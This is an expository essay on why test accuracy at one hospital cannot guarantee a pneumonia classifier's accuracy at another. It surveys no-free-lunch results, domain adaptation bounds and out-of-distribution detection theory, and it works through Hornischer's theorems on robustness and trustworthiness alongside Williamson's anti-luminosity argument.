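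The argument also works when only some of the images are new. If 40% of Hospital B's scans come from the new scanner, the model's errors on those scans in the two versions add up to 40% of all patients. So in at least one version, the model is wrong about at least 20% of all patients.

Knowing how common pneumonia is at Hospital B doesn't restore the guarantee, although it rules out reversing every label, which would turn a prevalence of 10% in B₁ into 90% in B₂. Suppose the prevalence is known to be 10%, and take two non-overlapping groups of images, G and H, each making up 10% of the hospital's scans. In B₁ only the patients in G have pneumonia, and in B₂ only those in H do. The two versions disagree about 20% of the images, and any classifier is wrong about each of those in exactly one version. Its two error rates therefore sum to at least 20%, so one of them is at least 10%. A model that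 labels everyone healthy is wrong about exactly 10% in both versions, so no classifier can guarantee better accuracy than one that ignores the images.

### Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorems

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can justify inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present his argument as a fork. Pure logic can't show that such inferences will succeed, because they could fail without contradiction. Past success can't show it either, because inferring future success from past success is an inference of the same kind. The two-hospitals argument is an instance of the first half, since B₁ and B₂ are both consistent with everything anyone has observed.

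The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are the best-known results of this type in machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell) describe each bowl, which makes eight kinds, each either tasty or not. If an algorithm is trained on six kinds and has to predict the other two, there are four ways the remaining labels could turn out. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both labels right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, its error is 50%. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of whatever pattern it finds in the first six kinds has the same average error.

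Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent, on average. Developers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, testing each one on held-out data and picking the best. On Wolpert's view, picking the best has no more formal justification than picking the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) likewise argues that if two scientists choose among algorithms by different fixed rules, there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

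The weak point is the averaging, because giving equal weight to every possible labelling amounts to assuming that the labels of unseen cases are random, and nobody could learn anything if they were. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert needs to justify this assumption and hasn't. They accept only the weaker claim that every algorithm that uses nothing but data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

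The two-hospitals argument doesn't rely on averaging either. Someone who thinks the odds against B₂ are a million to one can accept every step, but they would have to admit that those odds didn't come from the hospitals' data.

### Guarantees relative to a class of models

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend the standard algorithms. Many of these need two inputs, the data and a class of candidate classifiers the developer chooses. The simplest method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. If the class is finite and the n training cases are i.i.d., the expected error of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best one by at most √(ln(number of candidates) / (2n)). For a million candidates and 10,000 cases, this is about 2.6 percentage points, whatever the distribution. By the same mathematics, picking the candidate with the most training errors gives a classifier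 close to the worst in the class. A developer who has reason to think the class contains a good classifier therefore has reason to prefer the usual method.

This answers the sceptic at Hospital A well but doesn't help Hospital B much, because the guarantee, like the bound on a test score, holds only for new cases from the training distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that one can relax this condition a little, to include processes whose statistics stay constant over time, but not much further.

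An algorithm can pick a bad classifier for Hospital B even when the class it chooses from contains a good one. Suppose the class contains only the token rule and the patch rule from the earlier example. The patch rule is 90% accurate at both hospitals, but the algorithm picks the token rule, which is 95% accurate at Hospital A and 50% accurate at Hospital B.

A developer could solve the problem by limiting the candidates to a class so narrow that any model that does well at Hospital A also does well at Hospital B. The developer would then only need to find one that does well at Hospital A. But choosing that class requires an assumption about Hospital B that Hospital A's data can't support.

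The assumption needed to extend results from one setting to another can be modest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical slip. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". Hospital B might need to assume only that its scanner changes nothing but the contrast of an image, and engineers could have good evidence for that. The evidence would rest on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that a complete justification leads back to Hume's problem. This seems tolerable, because a hospital that relies on a thermometer is in the same position.

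### A bound on the error at the new hospital

Real hospitals usually have something in common, so one might hope to calculate how much the differences matter. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution should do well on another. Their best-known result is an upper limit on its error. Leaving aside the corrections for finite samples, for every classifier h in a class H:

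error of h at B ≤ error of h at A + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two hospitals' images differ, based on how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree about them. It is twice the largest gap, across all pairs, between a pair's disagreement rates at the two hospitals. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of errors at Hospital A and Hospital B that any single classifier in H achieves.

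The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong at Hospital B, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of h at B is at most the error of h* at B plus their rate of disagreement at B.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree at most ½d more often at B than at A.
3. At A, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors at A.

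Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose the token and patch rules are the only classifiers in H, and that among patients with the same diagnosis, having a token is independent of having a patch. The rules then disagree on 14% of X-rays at Hospital A. At Hospital B, where half the X-rays have a token regardless of disease, they disagree on 50%, so ½d is the difference, 36 points. Hospital B can measure its disagreement rate without any labels. If its labels were reversed but its images stayed the same, ½d would still be 36 points.

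| Patch rule | Hospital B as described | Same images, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error at Hospital A | 10% | 10% |
| ½d | 36 points | 36 points |
| λ | 20 points | 55 points |
| Upper limit on error at Hospital B | 66% | 101% |
| Actual error at Hospital B | 10% | 90% |

The two upper limits differ only in λ, which includes an error rate at Hospital B, so estimating it requires labelled cases from Hospital B. The bound is also very loose here, since even the favourable version allows an error of 66% when the actual error is 10%.

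Outside knowledge can give people reason to think λ is small. If a radiologist reads X-rays from both hospitals equally well, one way of reading them works at both. But H may not contain anything similar, and the radiologist's skill isn't part of the training data.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives another version of the bound, which replaces λ with the average difference between the two hospitals' labelling rules. That term is zero under covariate shift. But this version measures the difference between the hospitals' images by total variation distance, the largest gap between the two hospitals' probabilities for any set of images. If the hospitals share no images, this distance is 1, and the bound does not rule out the model being wrong every time.

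Some developers train models by minimising such an upper bound on the error, which *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) lists as one of two common strategies. For example, a developer can train a network to represent images so that the two hospitals look alike, which reduces the divergence, d. But suppose half the patients at each hospital are ill. The network could match Hospital A's ill patients with Hospital B's healthy ones, and vice versa. The error at Hospital A and the divergence would then both be close to zero, while the error at Hospital B would be close to 100%.

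### Why two plausible assumptions are not enough

Since λ is the troublesome term, it is natural to ask whether some other assumption could replace it. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that receive labelled cases from one setting and unlabelled cases from another. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small joint error. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates two of their theorems:

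- Covariate shift and a small joint error do not suffice for successful adaptation.
- Covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice either.

These are worst-case results. In some cases that satisfy both assumptions, a learner's error in the new setting is likely to exceed 50%.

Suppose every classifier in H is a cut-off on one measurement of lung density, from 0 to 1,000, and reports pneumonia above the cut-off. At Hospital A, all healthy patients score below 300 and all pneumonia patients score above 700, so cut-offs of 400 and 600 are both perfect. Hospital B's scanner gives every patient a score near 500. The cut-off of 400 is perfect at Hospital B if all its patients have pneumonia, and the cut-off of 600 is perfect if they are all healthy. In either case the joint error is zero, and covariate shift holds because the hospitals have no scores in common, but the learner has no way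 to choose between the two cut-offs.

To see why a small divergence doesn't help, suppose instead that Hospital A's scores are always even numbers and Hospital B's are always odd, with both spread evenly over the whole range. Two cut-offs disagree only about the scores between them, and any such interval contains almost equal shares of the even and odd scores, so the divergence is close to zero. If all patients scoring above 500 at Hospital A are ill, and only those patients, the data are equally consistent with the same pattern at Hospital B and with the reverse, where everyone below 500 is ill. In the reverse case, the cut-off that was perfect at Hospital A is wrong about nearly everyone at Hospital B.

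Both examples are artificial, but Ben-David, Lu and colleagues also prove a result about reweighting, a method developers use to give more influence to the training cases that resemble the new setting. They show that reweighting can greatly improve learning in one task and dramatically worsen it in another, even when the two tasks are indistinguishable in the training data. A hospital that used reweighting couldn't tell whether it had helped or hurt without labels of its own.

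Small divergence and small joint error together suffice, as the bound shows, but the amount of data needed can still be a problem. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the settings are related, the total sample required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled cases from the new setting. Hospital B's unlabelled scans can therefore be valuable, but only alongside assumptions that the scans can't confirm.

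### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A more cautious plan is to have the model decline to answer when an X-ray is unlike its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an algorithm can learn to do it from familiar cases alone. The paper uses "out-of-distribution" to mean cases from classes absent in training, such as a disease that none of the training X-rays showed.

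A mathematical proof shows that no algorithm for detecting unfamiliar cases can succeed in every setting if familiar and unfamiliar cases can look the same. For example, a faint shadow might be equally common in pneumonia patients and in patients with a new disease. The detector should accept images with the shadow if the new disease is rare and flag them if it is common. But the training data contain no cases of the new disease, so the detector cannot learn from them how common it will be.

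Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never look alike. Fang and colleagues prove this for any class of detectors that meets three conditions:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class can fit.
- For every possible input, at least one detector in the class would flag it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the class may accept.

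For ordinary fully connected neural networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays technically qualify, but the number of possible 224 × 224 images with 256 shades of grey has about 120,000 digits, so this probably helps little in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to detectors that rank cases, as measured by AUC, and concludes that nobody should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

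Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, but they begin with a stronger negative result. They disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper by proving that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases isn't enough to guarantee that detection can be learned, however many training examples the algorithm draws. If one in ten of the cases in use is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error below 9% in every setting without overlap, compared with 10% for a detector that never flags anything.

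Reliable detection becomes possible if there is a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, so that every unfamiliar image is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any image within τ of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as training images accumulate. If the familiar images also lie within a region of known size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many training images are enough. They also show that a suitably smooth distribution can replace the gap, and they suggest that real data may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work reasonably well.

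A known gap is plausible when someone mistakenly sends an abdominal scan to a chest X-ray model, but much less plausible when a new disease looks like pneumonia. Even a perfect detector finds only unfamiliar images, which aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. In the two-hospitals argument, it would flag every scan in both B₁ and B₂, even if the model happened to be right about all of them in one version. Zech and colleagues' network could tell which hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly, but that didn't show which pneumonia predictions were wrong.

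### When the test data come from a biased source

The same difficulty can arise even when a model stays in one setting. In *No Free Delivery Service*, Nickel (2024) considers data that people generate for their own reasons, such as film ratings. A film site has only the ratings its users chose to give, mostly for popular films, but the goal is to predict what every user would think of every film.

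Nickel represents the true ratings as a complete table with a row for each user and a column for each film. The table's rank is roughly the number of independent tastes needed to reproduce it. If the rank may be as high as k, the known ratings can determine the table only within a group of users and films where each member has at least k ratings linking it to others in the group. Outside any such group, many different tables fit the known ratings exactly. Nickel proves that no test on the known ratings can then bound the error on the missing ones, even if the test corrects for which ratings people chose to give.

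Most users and films have few ratings, so the condition fails quickly as tastes become more complicated. With parameters matched to a well-known set of book ratings, only 11.3% of users have enough ratings for a table of rank 20, and 0.2% for rank 100. Gathering more ratings in the same way hardly helps. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million items, it would take about 2 × 10²¹ more ratings, on average, to get one for a randomly chosen item.

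He also fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 to a standard set of film ratings. All of them reproduced the known ratings almost perfectly, but their predictions for the missing ones varied widely. The condition also held more often for some groups of users than for others. At rank 60, it held for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers, so a test could be informative about one group and not the other.

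The theorem assumes that every table consistent with the known ratings is equally probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticise a similar assumption in Wolpert, though it is more reasonable here because Nickel considers only tables of limited rank. The experiment with 100 tables avoids the assumption by exhibiting tables that disagree, but someone who knows about films might find most of them implausible. The theorem doesn't cover hospitals, but medical records have similar gaps because doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they suspect of having a disease.

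### Whether anyone can justify the missing assumption

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that relying on a test score involves two inferences. The model infers labels for new cases, and people infer that the next setting will be similar enough to the last. The model's inference is only as good as the human one. Statistical learning theory can't justify the human inference without circularity, because it starts by assuming that the cases come from one distribution, or at least that their order doesn't matter. Training on many hospitals doesn't solve this problem, since people must still assume that the next hospital will differ only in the ways that the earlier ones did.

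One solution, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is to aim for optimality instead of reliability. This strategy records how well each of m methods has done in past settings and averages their predictions for the next one, giving exponentially more weight to methods with better records. After n settings, its success rate is at most 1.78 × √(ln m / n) below that of the best method. This bound holds for any sequence of events, even if the future doesn't resemble the past.

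With ten methods and 20 hospitals, the shortfall could be as large as 60 percentage points, and lowering that limit to ten points would take about 730 hospitals. Even the best of the ten methods might be bad. The strategy also requires knowing how each method did in each setting, which Hospital B can't find out without correct diagnoses. Spelda and Stritecky accept that their justification has to change where the truth is inaccessible or unstable.

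### "Nature does not flip labels"

Many people will think B₂ is too silly to worry about. Pneumonia looks the way it does on an X-ray because of anatomy and physics, and a new scanner doesn't change which patients have it. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) responds similarly to the no-free-lunch theorem, saying that learning is possible only if we exclude such artificial cases.

This is a good reason not to expect a 50% error rate at every new hospital, and some of the models described earlier did transfer well. But it doesn't refute the argument, because we need anatomy and physics to rule out B₂; Hospital A's labelled X-rays and Hospital B's unlabelled scans are not enough. The assumption that nature does not flip labels may well be true, but it does not come from these data.

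It also does not rule out everything that could go wrong. The model receives pixel values, and a software setting can reverse those. A rule that relied on white patches would have used the wrong feature on Mount Sinai's colour-inverted X-rays. Treatment can also reverse a pattern, as it did in the death rates of pneumonia patients with asthma. The version of the argument with a known prevalence of 10% requires only that nobody knows which of the new images come from ill patients, so it does not depend on a reversal.

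A general belief that nature is regular is also too vague to help. The token rule and the patch rule both describe real regularities at Hospital A, and the token rule fits the data better. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any set of observations contains many patterns that lead to conflicting predictions. A radiologist would rightly rely on the patch, because infection causes the patch and a technician's habits explain the token. That is a specific claim about where each feature comes from, and Hospital B can check part of it by asking its technicians when they use the tokens.

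## The step-by-step argument against a fixed margin of robustness

Hospital B has to assume something about how it relates to Hospital A. It might assume that a model that works at one hospital also works at any hospital similar enough to it. Many people would similarly assume that if doctors may trust the label "pneumonia" on one X-ray, the model shouldn't change its answer on an almost identical one. Hornischer proves that such assumptions, though they look modest, are very strong when "similar enough" means within a fixed distance. If the possible cases form a space without gaps, the only behaviours that satisfy these assumptions are those the model shows in every case or in none.

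### The notation

Hornischer takes his symbols from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. A state s is a situation in which the model M operates. In the simplest case it is a single input, such as one X-ray. The letter φ stands for a behaviour, such as labelling the input "pneumonia".

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M, s ⊨ φ | In state s, model M shows behaviour φ |
| M, s ⊨ ¬φ | In state s, M does not show φ |
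| M, s ⊨ □φ | M shows φ in every state relevantly similar to s |
| M, s ⊨ ◇φ | M shows φ in at least one state relevantly similar to s |
| M ⊨ φ | M shows φ in every state |

These formulas describe only the model's behaviour, so M, s ⊨ φ doesn't imply that the model believes anything. The negation ¬φ means only that the behaviour φ is absent. If φ is labelling an X-ray "pneumonia", ¬φ holds both when the model answers "healthy" and when it declines to answer.

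The formula □φ expresses local robustness. With an arrow for "if … then", global robustness is M ⊨ φ → □φ.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Hornischer's Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- The realistic inputs form a path-connected space. This means that one can turn any realistic input into any other by a continuous change that passes only through realistic inputs.
- Two inputs are relevantly similar when the distance between them is less than ε, a positive number that is the same everywhere.
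- Every trustworthy behaviour is globally robust.

It follows that the model shows each trustworthy behaviour either on every realistic input or on none. To prove this, suppose φ is a trustworthy behaviour that the model shows on input s but not on input s′.

1. By the first assumption, a continuous path leads from s to s′. Cut it into N pieces so short that each of the points s₀, s₁, …, s_N is less than ε from the next, where s₀ is s and s_N is s′. A finite N is always enough, because a continuous path with two endpoints can't change arbitrarily fast.
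2. The model shows φ on s₀. Since φ is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly there, so □φ holds at s₀.
3. The distance from s₀ to s₁ is less than ε, so the model shows φ on s₁ too.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 leads to s₂, s₃ and eventually s_N. The model therefore shows φ on s′, which contradicts the starting point.

Suppose someone could X-ray a patient every hour, in exactly the same position, as she recovers from pneumonia over two weeks. If each image is within ε of the next, and the model labels the first "pneumonia" and the last "healthy", its label must change from "pneumonia" to "healthy" between two consecutive images. The "pneumonia" label on the earlier of those two images therefore lacks the required margin. Even a perfect model would have this problem, because the correct label also changes at some hour.

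The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the model is or how its developers trained it. Making ε smaller only adds steps to the chain. (If the margin can shrink without limit near a decision boundary, the steps may have to shrink too, and the chain may never cross the boundary.) Adding other requirements for trustworthiness, such as accuracy or fairness, doesn't help either, since they can only reduce the number of behaviours that qualify as trustworthy.

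### A chain of hospitals

A model's accuracy is measured over a population of cases, so a single X-ray is too small to be the state when we ask whether that accuracy is robust. Hornischer allows states to include the deployment distribution, so a state can be a hospital. He also notes that the theorem doesn't need a distance, only a similarity relation in which a chain of similar states links every state to every other.

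Suppose hospitals are replacing their scanners, and the model is right about 95% of images from the old type and 60% of images from the new type. If t is the share of a hospital's images that come from new scanners, then:

accuracy = 0.95 − 0.35t

Two hospitals count as similar if their values of t differ by at most 0.1. Let φ be "the model is at least 90% accurate", and suppose for now that hospitals can have any value of t from 0 to 1.

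| Share of new scans, t | Accuracy | φ | □φ | ◇φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 88% | No | No | Yes |
| 0.3 | 84.5% | No | No | No |
| 1 | 60% | No | No | No |

The model is accurate enough at t = 0.1 but not at the similar hospital with t = 0.2, so φ is not globally robust. Suppose each hospital buys the model because a similar hospital found it at least 90% accurate, then recommends it to the next without testing it. Each hospital differs only slightly from the one before, but after ten recommendations the model is in use at a hospital where it is wrong about 40% of patients.

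A stricter standard helps for one step. If the model is at least 93.5% accurate at one hospital, it is at least 90% accurate at every similar hospital, because a difference of 0.1 in t lowers accuracy by at most 3.5 points. But "at least 93.5% accurate" isn't globally robust either, since the model may be only 90% accurate at the next hospital. To guarantee 90% two steps away this way, the model would need to be at least 97% accurate at the first hospital, and it doesn't reach 97% anywhere.

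Another option is to require only that accuracy changes little between similar hospitals. In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, with a tolerance of five points, the model's accuracy is robust to each move between similar hospitals because it falls by only 3.5 points. Over ten such moves, however, it falls by 35 points.

This is consistent with Theorem 1, which allows behaviours that hold at every value of t. "Accuracy here is within five points of accuracy at every similar hospital" is one such behaviour, but a hospital can't learn from it how accurate the model is there.

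Whether a behaviour that holds everywhere is useful depends on the behaviour. A model that labels every X-ray "pneumonia" is worthless for diagnosis, but a buyer would want a model that is at least 90% accurate at every hospital. For labels, then, the theorem rules out any useful behaviour with a fixed margin. For accuracy, it shows that if meeting a standard at one hospital always guarantees meeting it at neighbouring hospitals, the model must meet that standard at every hospital in a connected chain or at none of them.

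### Feeling cold and removing grains of sand

Hornischer compares his proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about self-knowledge. Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems to be a good example, but Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out Williamson's argument that it is not. A woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, and all morning she attends carefully to whether she feels cold. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever she feels cold, she knows it. Williamson adds a margin-for-error principle, which says that if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Applied one millisecond at a time from dawn, these two claims imply that she feels cold at noon, which is false. Williamson keeps the principle and so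 rejects the claim that feeling cold is luminous.

| Williamson's argument | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|
| She feels cold | The model shows φ |
| She knows that she feels cold | The model shows φ robustly |
| Whenever she feels cold, she knows it | Whenever the model shows φ, it shows φ robustly |
| If she knows it now, she feels cold a millisecond later | If the model shows φ robustly in one state, it shows φ in the next similar state |

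Both arguments resemble the ancient sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand from a heap seems to leave a heap, but repeating this often enough leaves a single grain. Philosophers disagree about the solution, partly because "heap" is vague and nobody can say which grain makes the difference. *Tolerance and the distributed sorites* describes one proposal, under which removing any single grain from a heap leaves a heap, but this principle can't be applied repeatedly.

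The classifier is an easier case because its behaviour needn't be vague. If it labels an X-ray "pneumonia" whenever its score is above 0.5, the label changes at an exact point. The premise that a small change never makes a difference is therefore false, and we don't need to revise the rules of reasoning. The ban on repeated appeals would still be sensible advice for the chain of hospitals. A hospital might reasonably rely on a test at a similar hospital, but not on a recommendation that has passed through nine others.

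Weber and Colyvan's topological sorites is a version of the paradox for continuous spaces. Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, suggests that their argument may instead support the claim that sorites-type paradoxes can't arise in a cohesive environment. One can read Theorem 1 similarly. In a space without gaps, a behaviour that the model shows on some inputs but not others has no fixed margin.

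### The dispute over luminosity

Most critics of Williamson attack the margin-for-error principle, which he derives from the safety condition on knowledge. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, points out that safety rules out only nearby false beliefs. Suppose the woman stops believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold. She never believes it falsely, so her belief is safe up to the last cold moment, even though she doesn't feel cold a millisecond later. To rule this out, Williamson would need another premise, such as that if she believes she feels cold at one moment, she still believes it at the next. But that is a sorites premise too, since it implies that she believes she feels cold at noon.

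Srinivasan replies that a weaker premise is enough, namely that people tend to believe the same thing in very similar circumstances. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles will be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman's belief that she feels cold happens to end at the right moment, it could easily have lasted a millisecond too long. It would then have been false, so her true belief at the last cold moment isn't knowledge. The premise doesn't generate a sorites paradox, because it implies only that she has the belief in a similar possible case, not that she keeps it all morning.

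Berker answers that feelings and beliefs about them may be too closely connected for this. Perhaps a person who has paid careful attention can't believe that she feels cold unless she does. Then her belief could never be false, and Williamson can't assume otherwise without begging the question.

Srinivasan therefore defends a second version of the argument, about confidence rather than belief. She imagines Henrietta, who watches a glass drain and believes that it is at least half empty exactly when it is. Henrietta needs 80% confidence to believe something, and just before the glass is half empty she is 79% confident that it is. Srinivasan thinks so much confidence in a falsehood prevents Henrietta from knowing that the glass is half empty a moment later, when it has become true. Berker rejects this standard because only a sudden jump in confidence could satisfy it. A warning light that turns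 red above a certain temperature can't change colour instantaneously either, but people can rely on it. Srinivasan responds that her standard doesn't demand perfection, since people who fall short of it in borderline cases still know much of the time.

*Anti-luminosity* argues that Williamson's argument fails but reaches anti-luminosity results in a different way. *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo 2025) allows that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge but argues that it doesn't extend straightforwardly to belief.

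### What carries over to models

Berker's objection can't refute Theorem 1, because the counterpart of the margin-for-error principle, in the last row of the table, is true by the definition of □. If a model shows φ in every similar state, it shows φ in the next one.

The objection does count against the assumption that trustworthy behaviour must be robust in this sense. Berker considers a principle that people know something only if it is true in all similar cases, whether or not they would believe it in those cases. On that principle, someone looking at a green leaf might not know that it is green, because it could easily have been brown. This is absurd, because she would have noticed if it were brown. Likewise, the perfect model in the earlier blood-test example deserves trust even though its labels change at the cut-off.

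Berker's defence of luminosity helps much less when applied to a model. He grants that Williamson's argument works for conditions outside the mind, such as the temperature outdoors. If someone stopped believing it was cold outside at the exact moment it stopped being cold, that would be luck, because people can't sense temperature that precisely. Pneumonia is also a condition outside the model. A fixed classifier always gives the same label to the same pixels, but a second X-ray of the same patient would differ a little because of noise or breathing. If the patient is just ill enough to count as having pneumonia, the model could easily have given the same label to someone just below the line. Its label may then be correct without giving the doctor knowledge.

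This is a reason to distrust verdicts near the line, but not the others. The woman in Williamson's example does know that she feels cold at dawn. Hornischer's conclusion is broader because he calls a behaviour trustworthy only if users can trust it whenever the model shows it. A hospital could instead let its doctors trust the label "pneumonia" only on X-rays where the label has a sufficient margin. The chain would then stop at the first X-ray without that margin. The hospital would need a way to tell which X-rays have it, but it wouldn't have to give up every diagnosis because some are borderline.

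### Whether the cases form a chain

Hornischer says only that the path-connectedness of realistic images has some intuitive plausibility. He doesn't defend it further because his general no-go theorem doesn't need it, but Theorem 1 depends heavily on it.

To show that the label "pneumonia" lacks a fixed margin, it is enough to find one chain of realistic images from an X-ray with that label to one without it. The whole space of images doesn't have to be connected. The recovering patient provides such a chain if the scanner's resolution is fine enough and she could have been in the same position each time. Digital images change in jumps, but these can be much smaller than the margin. Hornischer suggests ε = 0.1 as an example, using ordinary geometric distance across all the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 shades, changing one pixel by one shade moves the image by only about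 0.004.

A robust behaviour can be useful when there are real gaps between groups of inputs. Hornischer puts two inputs in the same cluster if a chain of small steps connects them. A model must show a robust behaviour on every input in a cluster or on none of them, but the behaviour can differ between clusters. Chest X-rays and abdominal X-rays might form separate clusters, in which case a model could tell them apart with a fixed margin. Hornischer regards such cases as harmless. Problems arise when nearly identical images have different correct labels, as they do for any disease that develops gradually.

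Actual hospitals may well fall into clusters, because there are finitely many of them and some replace all their scanners at once. Suppose there are only five, with t at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.95 and 1. The model's accuracy is above 90% at the first three and below 62% at the other two. No chain of similar hospitals links the two groups, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply, and "at least 90% accurate" is globally robust even though it is false at two hospitals.

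But this kind of robustness can be lost without any change to the model or the five hospitals. If a sixth hospital opened with t = 0.15, where accuracy is 89.75%, the behaviour would stop being robust. Srinivasan makes the related point that knowledge requires avoiding error in similar possible cases as well as actual ones, since avoiding error in the actual ones could be luck.

If we count possible hospitals as well as actual ones, gaps between hospitals are hard to find. Between any two hospitals, there could be a third that draws a share w of its patients from the second and the rest from the first. As w rises from 0 to 1, the deployment distribution changes gradually from the first hospital's to the second's. If w rises in steps of 0.1, the probability of any given kind of case changes by at most ten percentage points per step. Such mixtures are plausible, since hospitals merge and urban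 hospitals acquire rural practices.

Counting every conceivable hospital would be excessive, though, because someone deciding whether to use a model this year has no obvious reason to care about a hospital that nobody will build. It seems more reasonable to count the states that could arise while the hospital relies on its latest test. A hospital with ten scanners, one of them new, has t = 0.1 if the scanners share the work equally. Replacing an old scanner with a new one would raise t to 0.2 and lower accuracy to 88%, so that state should count if the hospital might do this without testing the model again. If the hospital's rules require a new test first, and t is the only thing that can change, those rules create a gap in the chain.

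## Hornischer's no-go theorem, premise by premise

Theorem 1 applies only where a chain of similar cases links every case to every other, so it does not apply if the chain has a gap. Hornischer's main result, Theorem 2, starts from four principles about robustness and trustworthiness, each of which looks reasonable on its own. It needs no chain and no measure of distance.

To state the premises, let Eφ mean that the model shows φ in at least one state, which may be very different from the present one. Let ◇φ mean that the model shows φ in at least one state similar to the present one.

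| Principle | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □φ → φ | If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour |
| Robustness | φ → □φ, for trustworthy φ | If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly |
| Countermodels | ¬φ → E□¬φ, for trustworthy φ | If the model ever fails to show a trustworthy behaviour, then in some state it robustly fails to show it |
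| Moore-closure | If φ is trustworthy, so is φ ∨ □¬φ | If φ is trustworthy, so is "nobody can easily trick the model into φ" |

Theorem 2 states that if these principles hold in every state, then ◇φ ↔ □φ also holds in every state for every trustworthy φ. If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour in one similar state, it shows that behaviour in all of them. Hornischer calls this triviality. He doesn't define trustworthy behaviour, so the result covers any collection of behaviours that satisfies the principles.

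No reply to the theorem seems to have appeared in print by October 2026. The objections below come mostly from simple cases and from the older debate about a paradox that the proof is based on.

### The rules of the logic

Hornischer doesn't assume that □φ means "φ in every similar state". He only lists rules that □ has to obey, much as logicians reasoned about necessity before they had an agreed account of what it was. There are four groups of rules:

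- **Classical logic:** every tautology holds in every state, and so does anything that follows from what holds in every state.
- **Robustness and "and":** if the model robustly shows φ and ψ together, it robustly shows φ and it robustly shows ψ. Two behaviours that always occur together are also interchangeable after □.
- **"Somewhere" and "everywhere":** whatever the logic can prove holds everywhere, and if φ always brings ψ with it, a state with φ somewhere means a state with ψ somewhere.
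- **Consistency:** the logic doesn't prove a contradiction.

These rules are weak. For example, they don't let us infer that two behaviours are robust together because each is robust separately. Suppose a behaviour is robust if the model shows it on more than 70% of similar inputs. The model might show φ on 80% of them and ψ on 80%, but both together on only 60%. Most textbook logics of necessity include a rule that excludes such cases, but the theorem doesn't assume it.

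In related arguments, philosophers have disputed classical logic more than any other rule, but there is little reason to give it up here, because a classifier either returns the label "pneumonia" or doesn't.

### Factivity

If "robustly" means "in every similar state", Factivity is hard to deny, since every state is similar to itself. But it can fail if robustness is defined by probability. With the same 70% threshold as before, a model might label an X-ray "healthy" but label 80% of its slightly noisy copies "pneumonia". "Pneumonia" would then count as robust for the original X-ray, even though the model labels that X-ray "healthy".

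Hornischer answers by showing that the proof needs only a weaker principle, Weak-factivity, which has two parts and covers only trustworthy behaviours:

- □φ → ◇φ
- □◇φ → ◇φ

The symbol ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ, so with a 70% threshold it means that the model shows φ on at least 30% of similar inputs. The first part holds in the example, because 80% is more than 30%. The second part means, roughly, that if most of the inputs similar to this one are close to φ, then so is this one. Some ways of assigning the probabilities violate it, but it holds whenever each input gets a probability of at least 30% as a case similar to itself, which Hornischer finds natural if the probabilities represent degrees of similarity.

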